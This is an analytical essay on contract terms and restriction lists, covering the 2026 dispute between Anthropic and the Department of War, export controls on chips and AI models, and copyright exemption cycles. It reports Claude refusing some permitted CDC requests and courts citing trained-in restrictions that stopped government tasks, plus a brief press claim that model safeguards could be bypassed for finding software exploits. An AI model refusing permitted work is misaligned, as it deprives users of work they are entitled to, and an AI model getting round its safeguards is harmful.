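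The clerks get their spreadsheets either way, but the insurer may first have to spend 50 on scanning old files. It will do so if it expects to keep 100 but not if it expects to keep 40, in which case the two firms together lose a gain of 30. But if the insurer holds the rights and a new use would do the developer 150 of harm, the developer has to pay the insurer at least 100 to stop. A developer that expects such bills may sell a weaker model. Residual rights should therefore go to the side whose advance spending matters more. Hart and John Moore extended this analysis to groups of people and assets in 1990, and concluded that control should tend to go to people without whom the asset is worth little.

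Dylan Hadfield-Menell and Gillian Hadfield applied the theory to AI in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018), comparing the goal that designers give an AI system to an incomplete contract. A robot rewarded only for carrying boxes may knock over a vase in its path. A human employee walks around the vase, even though the employment contract doesn't mention it, because law and custom supply the missing term. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield argued that AI systems need something similar to fill the gaps in their goals.

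When the customer is an army, the two sides may not have time to bargain over a new use, and the use may affect other people. The simple version of the theory assumes that neither problem arises.

### "Any lawful use"

US defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) gives a largely uncontested history of the dispute. By January 2026, Anthropic's usage policy for the Pentagon allowed foreign intelligence analysis, some intelligence collection and offensive cyber operations, which went beyond the single example on the company's public page about exceptions. The policy had always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which a weapon can select and attack a target without a human decision.

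In autumn 2025 the Department told Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and accept a clause allowing "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept those two. On 9 January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, issued a memo that made "any lawful use" a required term in all the Department's contracts for AI services.

Both sides proposed restriction lists. Anthropic's draft prohibited uses in two subjects, while the Department's prohibited only unlawful uses, as defined by legislatures, courts and the Department's own regulations. Both drafts would have allowed the Department to go ahead with nearly every use that nobody had foreseen. They differed on Anthropic's two prohibited subjects and on who would decide whether a new use fell within them.

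At a meeting with Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on 24 February, Hegseth called the company's concerns "understandable" but said that other suppliers would never hold a veto over the Department. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept the clause. Otherwise he would designate the company a supply-chain risk, a label meant for suppliers who might sabotage government systems, or perhaps use the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide Claude without restrictions. The second threat implied that Claude was essential to national security, even though the first implied that it was a danger.

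Amodei refused on 26 February. He accepted that the Department makes military decisions, and he had repeatedly offered to help it move to another supplier. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with the company. The formal designation followed on 3 March, and Anthropic received the notice on 4 March. That same day Under Secretary Emil Michael, who had written the memo justifying the designation, emailed Amodei about their draft contract: "I think we are very close here."

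### Two laws and two rulings

Hegseth made the designations under two separate laws, as Anthropic (2026) pointed out in its appeal brief, and Anthropic had to challenge them in different courts. The two laws' definitions are similar, but the few words that differ mattered a great deal.

| | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Origin | Defence authorisation act for 2011 | Supply chain security act of 2018 |
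| Who might cause the harm | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What they might do | Sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted functions, or "otherwise subvert" a system | Sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted functions, extract data, or "otherwise manipulate" a product |
| Court | Federal district court, California | Federal appeals court, Washington (D.C. Circuit) |
| Ruling | For Anthropic, 27 August 2026 | For the Department, 2–1, 25 September 2026 |

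In California, Judge Rita Lin held that § 3252 deals with covert acts and hacking, and that a supplier does not become an adversary by openly insisting on a contract term. She also found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for publicly criticising it, and had denied the company a fair chance to respond beforehand. The government conceded that no statute authorised Hegseth's order that contractors stop all business with Anthropic. Lin did not require the Department to buy Claude and said it was free to choose its own supplier.

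In the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), Judge Gregory Katsas held for the majority that the Department had "ample support" for treating Claude as a risk, because Anthropic trains restrictions into the model and these had stopped it from doing tasks for government users more than once. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), the majority accepted that Anthropic's intentions were noble but held that motive is irrelevant under the 2018 act. Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She read "manipulate" in light of the words around it, such as "sabotage", and concluded that it covers only subversive and deceptive acts. The Supreme Court applied the same canon to the stolen aeroplane in *McBoyle*.

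Congress had written both definitions with tampered components in mind, so the judges were themselves deciding whether an old entry covered a case its drafters probably never imagined. In *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, Frazier (2026) criticises the majority for relying on a dictionary when Congress's words describe the threats the law was meant to address. The text also gave the majority some support, because Congress chose "any person" in 2018 after writing "an adversary" in the earlier law.

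Because the two statutes are worded differently, both courts could be right about their own, and the D.C. Circuit's majority said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's reading of § 3252. The wording doesn't explain the disagreement over free speech. Lin found that the Department acted because of Anthropic's public criticism, while Katsas found that it acted because Anthropic refused a contract term.

Lin's ruling removed the government-wide ban and the order to contractors, while the D.C. Circuit's ruling left Claude excluded from the Department's own systems and from contractors' work for it. On 13 October Anthropic asked all the judges of the D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) quotes Anthropic's argument that the decision gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit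 Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks a rehearing is likely because the full court has reversed panels that sided with the executive in three major cases since 2018. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* listed the case as open in November 2026.

### What OpenAI and Google accepted

OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Department within hours of the ban on Anthropic, and then published parts of the text. The agreement lets the Department use OpenAI's models for "all lawful purposes", but the models may not independently direct autonomous weapons where law, regulation or Department policy requires human control. In early March, after public criticism, the two sides added a commitment that the Department would not intentionally use the models for domestic surveillance of Americans, including through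 personal data it buys. Intelligence agencies within the Department, such as the National Security Agency, would need a further agreement to use the models. OpenAI also kept control of its safety filters and ran the models in its own cloud instead of handing them over.

These terms restrict much the same uses as Anthropic's two prohibitions. The surveillance term adds a restriction of its own, because it names a practice that the law might otherwise allow. The weapons term mostly refers to existing rules, some of which the Department writes. If the Department relaxed its policy on human control, the term would seem to weaken too. OpenAI said this would not happen, because the agreement refers to the laws and policies in force when the parties signed it. In an internal memo that leaked in March, Amodei called the safety arrangements "safety theater".

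xAI accepted the all-lawful-use standard for classified work in February. According to press reports in April, Google agreed to "any lawful government purpose". Its contract reportedly states that the models are not intended for domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight, but also that Google has no right to veto lawful operational decisions. Grossman and Hart would recognise the last term as an explicit grant of residual rights to the customer. The statement about intended uses then tells the Department what Google would prefer, and may do little more.

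### Could a supplier's restrictions fail the military?

The Department mainly argues that a commander in the middle of an operation cannot negotiate over a use nobody foresaw, and that a supplier with a veto would have the most bargaining power at that moment. Michael stated in court that Anthropic's leaders had told him in December 2025 that the Department would have to call them in real time for an exception to either prohibition. That procedure would work much better for an insurance office than during a missile attack. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) quotes Katsas on the "deeply sobering prospect" of constrained models shutting down and causing operations to fail.

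Such a failure could have two causes, and the "any lawful use" clause deals with only one of them. The first is the contract. Anthropic cannot see how the Department uses Claude or switch off a model it has delivered, so a contractual restriction can't stop a use by itself. A contractor could still suspend work for fear of breaching it. The Department had some reason to worry about this, because an Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor about Claude's role in a sensitive operation, which media reports in the court record identify as the capture of Venezuela's president on 3 January 2026. But the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found no sign that Anthropic had tried to stop Claude's use in the operation, and Amodei told the Department before the ban that he did not object to that use.

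The second possible cause is the model's training. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the ordinary commercial version of Claude, found that it refused some of the agency's requests. Anthropic worked with its partners to fix the problem. A clause allowing every lawful use would not have prevented those refusals, because changing a contract does not retrain a model. The problem is also not unique to Anthropic. The government conceded to Lin that Claude is no riskier than any other "black box" model.

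The Department tests each new version of Claude before using it, which reduces the risk of a surprise refusal. Some risk remains with any supplier, because the tests can't cover operations that nobody has imagined. The D.C. Circuit's majority added that the Department needs new versions and that Anthropic's training shapes every one. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026) reported that two of the judges had already suggested at the hearing in May that unpredictable AI and a lack of trust in the supplier might be reason enough.

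All of this gives the Department a good reason to choose another supplier. Thayer (2026) defends the Department in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, arguing that a supplier of critical AI creates uncertainty when it reserves control over lawful military uses. He also accepts that a company may decline the government's business. The argument for the wider exclusion is that the Department could not quickly work out where its contractors relied on Claude. That might justify removing Claude from military systems, but the Department could do so under ordinary purchasing rules without calling the supplier a security risk.

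The label also weakens the developer's bargaining position. In the spreadsheet example, the developer could ask for 60 because it was free to refuse. If refusing would cost it 500 in lost business with other customers, it would accept the use without payment, and even accept a use that did it 400 of harm. The customer then holds the residual rights in practice, whatever the contract provides. Henderson warned that whichever company replaces Anthropic would also have to agree to the Secretary's demands or risk the same label.

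### Is "lawful" a complete list?

Anthropic argues that AI enables surveillance "in ways that existing law was not written to address". Location records are a good example. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the Supreme Court held that police generally need a warrant to obtain a week or more of a person's location history from a phone company. The Defense Intelligence Agency told a senator in 2021 that it did not think the ruling required a warrant for data it buys from brokers.

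The cost of labour long limited what an agency could do with such data. An analyst who spent ten minutes on each of a million people's records would need about 80 years of full-time work. Clio, Anthropic's tool for studying conversations, can process a million conversations for about $490. Location records differ from conversations, but the difference in cost is large enough that the comparison still holds. Congress had little reason to prohibit a kind of surveillance that nobody could afford, so a contract that permits whatever is lawful now permits it by default. This leakage comes from the law that the Department's clause relies on.

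The argument shows that the law has a gap, but not that an AI company should fill it. Voters cannot remove Amodei as they can a government, and the term "mass surveillance" is also unclear in some cases, such as a search through the posts of everyone who attended one protest. Anthropic's prohibition also binds only its own customers. If the Department can buy a similar model without the restriction, Anthropic's refusal keeps the company out of the surveillance but may not prevent it. The refusal protects the public mainly if other suppliers insist on something similar, as OpenAI did after the first version of its terms drew criticism.

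Anthropic's argument on weapons was mostly about reliability. It thought Claude could not carry out lethal autonomous warfare safely, given the harm a mistake would do. A developer is well placed to know how its model fails, so this is a good reason for the prohibition today, but it will weaken if the models improve. A prohibition of this kind should therefore include a test for when to lift it, or it will stay in place after the reason for it is gone.

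"Lawful" is also a weaker limit on weapons than it sounds, because no US statute generally forbids autonomous weapons. The main American rule is a Department directive that calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", and the Department can revise it without asking Congress. So when the laws of war leave a use open, the Department, as the customer, can largely decide what the clause permits.

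The two sides could let the Department decide urgent cases first and have a reviewer rule on them afterwards. If an urgent use might fall under a prohibition, the Department could go ahead and report it within, say, 30 days to a reviewer with security clearance whom both sides had accepted. The reviewer's ruling would bind both sides from then on. Anthropic could leave the contract after a notice period but could not interrupt an operation. This arrangement would meet the Department's concern about delay and give later users a record of rulings. It would work less well for the uses Anthropic most wanted to prevent, because a reviewer cannot undo a mistaken killing 30 days later. The two sides would still have to agree in advance on what counts as lethal autonomous warfare, with examples, and keep those examples up to date.

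## Stopping harmful uses the list does not name: export controls

The Commerce Department briefly restricted the use of Anthropic's models while the Department of War was fighting the company's own limits on Claude. On 12 June 2026 it told Anthropic that the company needed a licence before any foreigner could use its two newest models. The department used one of several legal tools for stopping exports that its export-control list does not name, because it was not enforcing any entry on the list that covered an AI model.

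### How the Commerce Control List works

The Commerce Control List is a restriction list, so leakage is its main danger. The first digit of each entry's code shows which of ten categories it belongs to, such as electronics, and the letter shows the type of item, such as equipment, software or technology (roughly, know-how). An exporter compares the product with the entry's technical description, then checks whether the entry's reasons for control apply to the destination country.

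Many entries set a numerical threshold. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Emerging Technology Division* summarises one clause as covering microwave transistors with a peak output above 5 watts across a certain frequency band. A transistor rated at 4.9 watts falls outside that clause. If no other entry describes it, it goes into the residual class, EAR99, and the exporter can usually ship it without a licence.

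A numerical limit lets an exporter classify a product from its data sheet, without knowing the buyer's plans. But a manufacturer can also use the limit to design a product that falls outside the list entry, and officials can set a limit only for a product they have already thought about.

### A temporary category with a one-year clock

In April 2012 the Bureau of Industry and Security created a holding category, 0Y521, for items it wants to control before it has worked out a permanent entry. The Y stands for whichever letter fits the item. An item belongs there if it gives the United States a significant military or intelligence advantage, or if foreign policy justifies controlling it (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2012). The Departments of Defense and State have to agree. Exporters then need a licence for every country except Canada, and they cannot appeal against the classification.

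The control lapses after one year unless the bureau moves the item to a permanent entry or extends the period. It can extend the period twice, by a year each time, if the government has asked the other countries in the relevant export-control group to adopt the same control. Some companies that commented on the draft thought three years was too long. The bureau replied that three years might occasionally be too short, and allowed further extensions if its head found them in the national interest.

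Exporters don't have to ask whether an unlisted product belongs in the category. The product stays in EAR99 until the bureau publishes a description of it, so the government has to notice which products belong in the category.

The bureau has used the category for AI once. On 6 January 2020 it added software for training a neural network to recognise objects, such as vehicles and houses, in satellite images and similar data. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addition of Software Specially Designed To Automate the Analysis of Geospatial Imagery* (2020) applied only to software that let users pick out example objects through a graphical interface, standardised the scale, colour and rotation of those examples, trained a "Deep Convolutional Neural Network" on them, and used the trained network to find such objects in images.

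This description was narrow and soon out of date. It did not cover a program that a user controlled by typing commands, because the program had no graphical interface. In October 2020 Google researchers published the vision transformer, which recognises images with a different kind of network. The Telegraph Act had described what the apparatus did, but this entry described how the software worked, so a newer design could do the same job without being covered.

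Within the first year, the government proposed the control to the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of 42 states that coordinates export controls on arms and on goods with both civilian and military uses. The group did not formally meet in 2020 because of the pandemic, so the bureau extended the control in January 2021. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Export Control Classification Number 0Y521 Series Supplement* (2022), the group's limited discussions in 2021 left too little time for the proposal, and the bureau extended the control again. The members never reached consensus, and the control expired in January 2023. Under the rules, the software returned to EAR99.

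The Bureau of Industry and Security could have extended the control by declaring it to be in the national interest. It has not explained why it didn't, but a control that no other country shares mostly loses American companies sales once foreign competitors can supply the same product. The expiry date forced officials to consider whether to keep the control, which is a good argument for putting one on any emergency entry. Officials still have to remove old entries afterwards. The bureau's table of 0Y521 items shows the software beside its lapse date of 6 January 2023, along with an epoxy that hides components from X-ray imaging and was due to lapse in November 2016.

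### Clauses about the use and the buyer

An exporter can send a laboratory freezer to most hospitals abroad without a licence. A catch-all clause requires a licence for the same freezer if the exporter knows that the buyer will use it to store germs for weapons. Similar clauses cover nuclear weapons, missiles, and certain military and intelligence uses. Other rules depend on who the buyer is. The bureau publishes an Entity List of foreign companies and institutions that need special scrutiny, and American suppliers need a licence to send many of them even EAR99 goods.

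How far these clauses reach depends on what "knows" means. Under the regulations, knowledge includes awareness of a high probability, and officials can infer it when a seller deliberately avoids learning the facts. The bureau also publishes "red flags", such as a customer who won't say what a product is for or who orders equipment that doesn't suit its business. An exporter who sees one is supposed to ask questions before shipping.

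Officials can also supply the knowledge themselves. In an "is informed" letter, the bureau tells one company that it needs a licence for particular exports because the bureau considers them risky. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) notes that the government does not publish these letters, has sent them fairly regularly to companies selling chips and chipmaking equipment to China, and often follows them with broader public rules.

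On 26 August 2022, for example, the bureau sent such a letter to Nvidia, the American company that designs most of the chips used to train AI models. It required Nvidia to get a licence before selling its A100 and H100 chips to China. The letter stopped the sales while officials finished a public rule, which followed 42 days later.

### Chips designed to fall just below the limit

The rule of 7 October 2022 added an entry for advanced chips, 3A090, under which a chip needed a licence for export to China only if it reached both of two limits. The first was a performance score of 4,800. The score is the number of operations a chip can do each second, in trillions, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. The A100 does 312 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so it scores 312 × 16 = 4,992. The second limit was a speed of 600 gigabytes a second for exchanging data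 with other chips, which the A100 matched exactly. This speed matters because developers train large models on thousands of chips at once.

A month later, in November 2022, Nvidia announced the A800 for Chinese customers. It had the A100's performance score but exchanged data at 400 gigabytes a second, so it was legal to sell without a licence. In March 2023 the company confirmed that it had made a similar version of the H100, the H800.

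On 17 October 2023 the bureau replaced the entry and dropped the limit on data exchange, so a score of 4,800 was now enough by itself. To stop buyers from combining many weaker chips, it also introduced performance density, which is the score divided by the chip's area in square millimetres. The entry now also covered data-centre chips that scored at least 2,400 with a density of at least 1.6, or at least 1,600 with a density of at least 3.2. The rule was due to take effect on 17 November, but the bureau applied it to Nvidia's main products on 23 October, 350 days after Nvidia announced the A800.

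By November 2023 the press was reporting on Nvidia's next chip for China, the H20. It scored 2,368 with a density of about 2.9, just under both of the lower limits. The rules no longer limited data exchange, so Nvidia gave the chip a data exchange speed of 900 gigabytes a second, faster than the A100's.

| Chip | Performance score | Data exchange (GB per second) | October 2022 entry | October 2023 entry |
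|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 600 | Covered | Covered |
| A800 | 4,992 | 400 | Not covered | Covered |
| H800 | About 15,800 | 400 | Not covered | Covered |
| H20 | 2,368 | 900 | Not yet on sale | Not covered |

Nvidia had complied with the text each time. The sales made before the entry changed still mattered, because those chips stayed in China. The Chinese company DeepSeek reported in December 2024 that it had trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800s.

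The bureau stopped the H20 with another letter on 9 April 2025, nearly eighteen months after it had revised the entry. Nvidia took a charge of $4.5 billion for chips and components it could no longer use. By July the government had told the company it would grant licences, and in August it agreed to grant them in return for 15% of the revenue.

A rule of January 2026 then eased controls on much stronger chips, which the bureau had normally refused to license for sale to China. The bureau now considers applications case by case for chips that score below 21,000 and have a memory speed below 6,500 gigabytes a second, subject to conditions such as independent testing in the United States and a cap on sales volumes. Nvidia's H200 qualifies, although it scores more than three times the 2022 limit. The government can therefore revise a limit to close a gap or to open one deliberately, and exporters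 cannot tell from the technical description which it will prefer next year.

A vaguer entry would have been harder to design around. If the bureau had written "chips suitable for training advanced AI models", Nvidia could not have been confident that the A800 was legal. But a company making graphics cards for video games could not have been sure about its own products either. It might be better to keep the numerical limits and add a clause for products that a company redesigns mainly to get below them, though officials would then have to prove the purpose of a design.

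### A letter about an AI model

The only export control entry specifically for model weights, the numbers a model learns in training, came from a January 2025 rule. It covered the unpublished weights of models trained with at least 10²⁶ operations. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would rescind the rule, and it does not enforce it.

Thirteen months after that announcement, on 12 June 2026, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick signed a letter requiring a licence before Anthropic gave any foreign person access to its Mythos and Fable models. *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Mayer Brown, says the requirement covered foreigners on Anthropic's own staff in the United States. According to press reports, another company had warned officials that researchers could get round the models' safeguards and use the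 models to find and exploit software flaws. Anthropic considered the weaknesses minor and said that other models shared them.

Anthropic could not separate foreign users from Americans at short notice, so it switched off both models for everyone. On 26 June Lutnick exempted certain trusted partners and Anthropic's foreign employees from the requirement for Mythos 5. Four days later he withdrew the requirement for both models. The episode lasted 18 days, according to Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026).

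A letter therefore almost eliminates amendment lag, but this one was far broader than the danger that prompted it. The clause it cited concerns military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia, but the licence requirement applied to all foreigners worldwide. An American hospital that used Fable 5 also lost access.

The legal basis was also weak. Export law defines technology as information needed to develop, produce or use another item, and Mayer Brown notes that the letter did not identify any such item. In advisory opinions of 2009, 2011 and 2014, the bureau had said that using software over the internet was not an export if no code or technology was transferred. Companies relied on those opinions, which were still on the bureau's website. Congress was considering a bill to give the bureau power over remote access, which suggests the bureau did not already have it. An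 Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to have the letter set aside.

Jeffrey Kessler, the head of the bureau, told a House committee that other agencies had not reviewed the decision and that the law did not require them to, according to S&P Global (2026). The 0Y521 procedure would have required the agreement of two other departments and a public description. Other AI developers would have learned from that description whether their own models were at risk, but after the letter they could only guess.

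Mayer Brown suggests that the bureau could use 0Y521 for AI models once it has identified the technical features that worry it. That would be fairer to developers, and the controls would have an expiry date. But the bureau would first need a very reliable way to measure a model's hacking skill, and developers might train models to score just below the limit. A sensible compromise would be for a letter to lapse after perhaps 60 days unless the bureau had published an entry by then.

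### The entry that caught security researchers

An entry can also cover too much from the start. In December 2013 the members of the Wassenaar Arrangement agreed to control tools connected with "intrusion software". They were worried about companies that sold governments the means to spy on dissidents' phones and computers.

The export controls defined intrusion software as software that is designed to avoid detection by monitoring tools or defeat a device's protections, and that either takes or changes data or makes a program run instructions from outside. They covered the systems for creating, delivering and operating this software, and the technology for developing it. They did not cover the software itself, because that would have made every victim of an infection a possible exporter.

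Security researchers use the same techniques. A researcher in Boston who finds a flaw in a German company's browser may write a short program that exploits it, to prove the flaw is real, and send the program to the company with an explanation. That explanation could count as technology for developing intrusion software, because the entry described a method, which is the same whether a person wants to spy on someone or repair a browser.

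The EU put the entry into its own list at the end of 2014. In May 2015 the United States published a draft that would have required licences for much of this work, and it received almost 300 comments. Google said it might need tens of thousands of licences. The same year, HP withdrew its sponsorship of a phone-hacking contest in Japan because of the legal difficulties. Most of the evidence is predictions like Google's and decisions to hold back like HP's. Even so, the objections persuaded the American government to drop its draft and ask the other members to change the text.

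Members of the Wassenaar Arrangement made only minor changes to its controls on intrusion software in 2016. In December 2017 they exempted technology exchanged to report security flaws or respond to attacks, and narrowed the software controls to tools that command and control intrusion software. The exemptions were in effect a short list of permitted uses within a restriction. The American version of the controls took effect only in March 2022, more than eight years after members agreed to the original controls in 2013.

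Amendment lag did some good in this case, because the US government was slow to adopt the 2013 text and American researchers avoided the worst of it. Countries that adopted it quickly were bound by it for about three years. The delay also helped spyware companies. It would have been better to show researchers the draft before the members voted, since they saw the problem as soon as they read it.

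### Amendment by consensus

Wassenaar normally changes its lists once a year. Members submit proposals, their experts discuss them over the following months, and the members meet each December to adopt those that none of them opposes. Each member then has to change its own law.

This last step takes time even when everyone agrees. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Export Administration Regulations* (2021), the United States adopted some of the decisions of December 2019 in October 2020 and the rest on 29 March 2021, nearly sixteen months after the meeting. Lists need routine repair as well as new entries, and many of the changes loosened or clarified old entries. One exempted certain shotguns used to slaughter farm animals, and another narrowed an entry on heat-resistant fibres that had covered many types unsuitable for the high-stress uses it was meant to control.

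Russia is a member of Wassenaar and has blocked most significant proposals since its full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022. Wassenaar discussions are confidential, so outsiders cannot link each failed proposal to a particular objection, but the effect shows in the bureau's record of controls on emerging technologies. The latest controls from Wassenaar date from 15 August 2022. Controls continued to come from the Australia Group, which covers chemical and biological weapons and does not include Russia, with four marine toxins added in January 2023 and machines for making peptides in December 2024. The Australia Group also decides by consensus, which suggests a consensus rule can work until one member has a reason to obstruct the rest.

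The same rule makes old entries hard to remove. The Hinrich Foundation's *Optimizing export controls for critical and emerging technologies* (2024), which summarises a report by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, explains that the bureau can fairly easily drop an entry it adopted alone. To drop a shared entry, it needs the other members' consent, or it risks weakening the whole arrangement. When Wassenaar is blocked, outdated entries therefore tend to stay on the list, in addition to unlisted goods getting through.

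Since 2022, groups of states have worked around the block by adding matching entries to their national lists. After the American rules of October 2022, Japan restricted 23 types of chipmaking equipment from July 2023, and the Netherlands restricted some of its own from September. Spain, France, Britain and Canada, among others, adopted similar controls on quantum computers in 2023 and 2024. In September 2024 the United States introduced controls on quantum computers and other technologies. It waived the licence for many exports to countries with equivalent controls, which gave other governments a reason to copy the American text. The EU, which used to wait for groups like Wassenaar, added quantum computers and other items to its common list in November 2025.

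These groups can act within months, and one hostile member can't stop them. But an exporter has to follow several national texts that may come to differ, and a buyer can still turn to a country that hasn't joined. The groups work best for products that only a few countries can make, such as the machines that print advanced chips. Many countries can write software for analysing satellite images, so a small group probably couldn't have saved the bureau's 2020 control.

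### China's draft list of AI technologies

China can change its export list without any other country's agreement. The *Chinese Catalogue of Technologies Prohibited or Restricted from Export* (2025), issued by the Ministry of Commerce and the Ministry of Science and Technology, has one part for technologies that nobody may export and a longer part for those that need approval. On 16 October 2026, the two ministries proposed 40 additions, 23 of which concern AI.

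*China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026), from the state-run newspaper Global Times, gives examples from the prohibited part, including the core technology of large models trained on the state's key sensitive data and of AI agents that serve national defence, critical information infrastructure or core government work. These entries depend on a model's training data or an agent's use. A developer has to judge which data the state would consider key, and cannot avoid the controls by staying below a numerical threshold, as Nvidia did.

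The draft covers running a restricted model on servers abroad but leaves out access through websites, apps and APIs, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). Washington's June letter had treated such access as an export. China's choice protects its AI companies' foreign sales and stops foreigners from copying the technology. It does much less to stop misuse, because a criminal abroad can ask a model for malicious software through an app just as well as on a private server. The commerce ministry gave preventing such misuse as one of its reasons for the controls.

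The draft does not cover technology that is already public through open-source releases or academic papers, since listing it would not take back the copies people have already downloaded. The draft would also simplify licensing for new open-source exports.

The ministries took comments until 15 November. From the day the draft appeared, they required exporters to register certain transfers pending the final rules. *China won't stop its AI from going global, but it wants control* (2026), from ChinaTechNews, reports that DeepSeek and another developer, MiniMax, had completed registration by 22 October, six days after the draft appeared. Registration is useful between a draft and a final text because it slows exports far less than a ban would and lets officials see what companies are sending abroad before they settle the wording. But if a company only has to register, it also has time to export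 a technology that the final list will prohibit.

### What catch-all clauses ask of exporters

Catch-all clauses seem to solve most of these problems, because they cover new products from the first day and a company can't escape them by changing a specification. But they require a salesperson to make a judgment that officials would otherwise have made once for everybody.

Suppose a sale would earn an exporter a profit of 10,000, but the buyer might be working for a foreign weapons programme, in which case the sale would do 200,000 of harm and the exporter would face a penalty of 2 million. These figures are invented. Counting only the profit and the harm, the sale is worth making if the chance of a bad buyer is below 5%. But an exporter who expects the authorities to discover every bad sale will refuse whenever the chance is above 0.5%. It will turn away many harmless customers whom officials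 will never hear about.

If the authorities catch only one bad sale in a hundred, the expected penalty falls to 20,000. A purely selfish exporter will then sell unless the chance of a bad buyer is above 50%. The same clause can block too much or too little, depending on how well the government enforces it. According to the Hinrich Foundation's summary, the bureau struggles to get the money and staff it needs. This suggests that careless sellers will let bad sales through, while careful ones probably still refuse too many legitimate buyers.

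Companies made the second complaint about the October 2022 chip rules, which combined the new entry with clauses about supercomputers and chip factories. One commenter, quoted by the Bureau of Industry and Security (2023), expected firms without specialist lawyers to "over-comply" by refusing legitimate sales. Another estimated that the rules affected tens of millions of products. The bureau did not accept that only experts could understand the rules, but it simplified the calculations and added five red flags.

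Red flags reduce the burden on sellers by identifying which facts matter. The Entity List reduces it further by naming dangerous buyers, since a seller can check a name in a minute. But this list can also become outdated. The bureau has removed only about seven names a year since 2008, so a company that has changed its business may stay listed long after the reason for listing it is gone.

The case for a catch-all is therefore strongest where the harm is grave and the seller can see signs of it. A laboratory equipment seller may notice that a customer claiming to be a dairy has no cows. A chip distributor sees much less, because the buyer can resell the chips or rent out their computing power to anybody. An AI company that runs a model on its own servers is better placed than either, since it can usually see what customers ask for, though often not who they are or where they live. Such a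 company can get the knowledge it needs to comply with a harmful-use clause from its logs, but complying with the June letter required knowing every user's nationality, which Anthropic could not establish in time.

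## Setting the timetable for amendments: US digital-lock exemptions and the EU AI Act

A letter or a catch-all clause can stop a harmful use within days, but the list stays wrong until whoever maintains it amends it. Some lists are amended only at set times, so much of the delay comes from waiting for the next one.

### The average wait under a fixed cycle

Suppose a keeper takes requests once every T months, then needs P months to decide and put the new text into effect. A use that appears the day before a deadline reaches the keeper almost at once, while one that appears the day after waits nearly T months. If new uses appear evenly through the cycle, the average wait for a deadline is T/2, so the average lag is:

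- T/2 + P

The shortest possible lag is P and the longest is T + P.

The US digital-lock exemptions run on a three-year cycle, so T is 36 months. In the ninth proceeding, petitions were due by 25 August 2023, according to the U.S. Copyright Office's *Section 1201 Rulemaking* (2024). The final rule, the Office's *Exemption to Prohibition on Circumvention of Copyright Protection Systems* (2024), took effect on 28 October 2024. P is therefore 430 days, or about 14 months.

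| Stage of the ninth proceeding | Ended | Days |
|---|---|---|
| Office sorts the petitions into classes | 19 October 2023 | 55 |
| Three rounds of written comments | 19 March 2024 | 152 |
| Public hearings | 18 April 2024 | 30 |
| Office follows up, analyses the record and consults | 18 October 2024 | 183 |
| Librarian of Congress adopts the rule | 28 October 2024 | 10 |

The average lag is therefore 18 + 14 = 32 months, and the longest is 50 months. A use that first appeared on 25 August 2026, the day after the latest deadline for petitions, would reach the list in October 2030 if the Office keeps to the same timetable.

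Running the same proceeding every year would cut the average lag to 6 + 14 = 20 months, but the Office would have to open each round before it had finished the last. Keeping the three-year cycle but deciding in two months instead of fourteen would give the same average. Shortening the decision by a month saves every applicant a month, while shortening the cycle by a month saves the average applicant only half a month. In the insurer's first example, increasing the lag from 52 weeks to 32 months would raise the expected loss of forbidding an unlisted use from about 51 to about 136, compared with 4 for allowing it.

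The formula gives the wait for a request that the keeper grants the first time, so it underestimates the average wait if the keeper refuses some requests at first. If each request had an even chance of success in every round, applicants would need two rounds and wait 68 months on average.

New uses of AI also tend to arrive in bursts after a model's release, so whether people can petition in time depends partly on luck. ChatGPT came out nine months before the 2023 deadline, which gave people time to petition about research on such systems. If it had come out in September 2023, they could not have obtained an exemption before October 2027.

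### From petition to exemption

The U.S. Copyright Office's *Exemptions to Permit Circumvention of Access Controls on Copyrighted Works* (2026) sets out the procedure for the current round. A petitioner uses a short form to explain in plain terms who wants access to which works, for what purpose, and what stops them. Supporters don't have to prove their case until the Office has grouped the petitions into classes. They must then show that the ban on breaking digital locks harms people's ability to make lawful uses of a class of works, or probably will within three years. Opponents answer in a second round of comments and supporters reply in a third.

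After the hearings, the Office consults the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), an agency in the Commerce Department. The Register of Copyrights, who heads the Office, then makes a recommendation to the Librarian of Congress, who decides.

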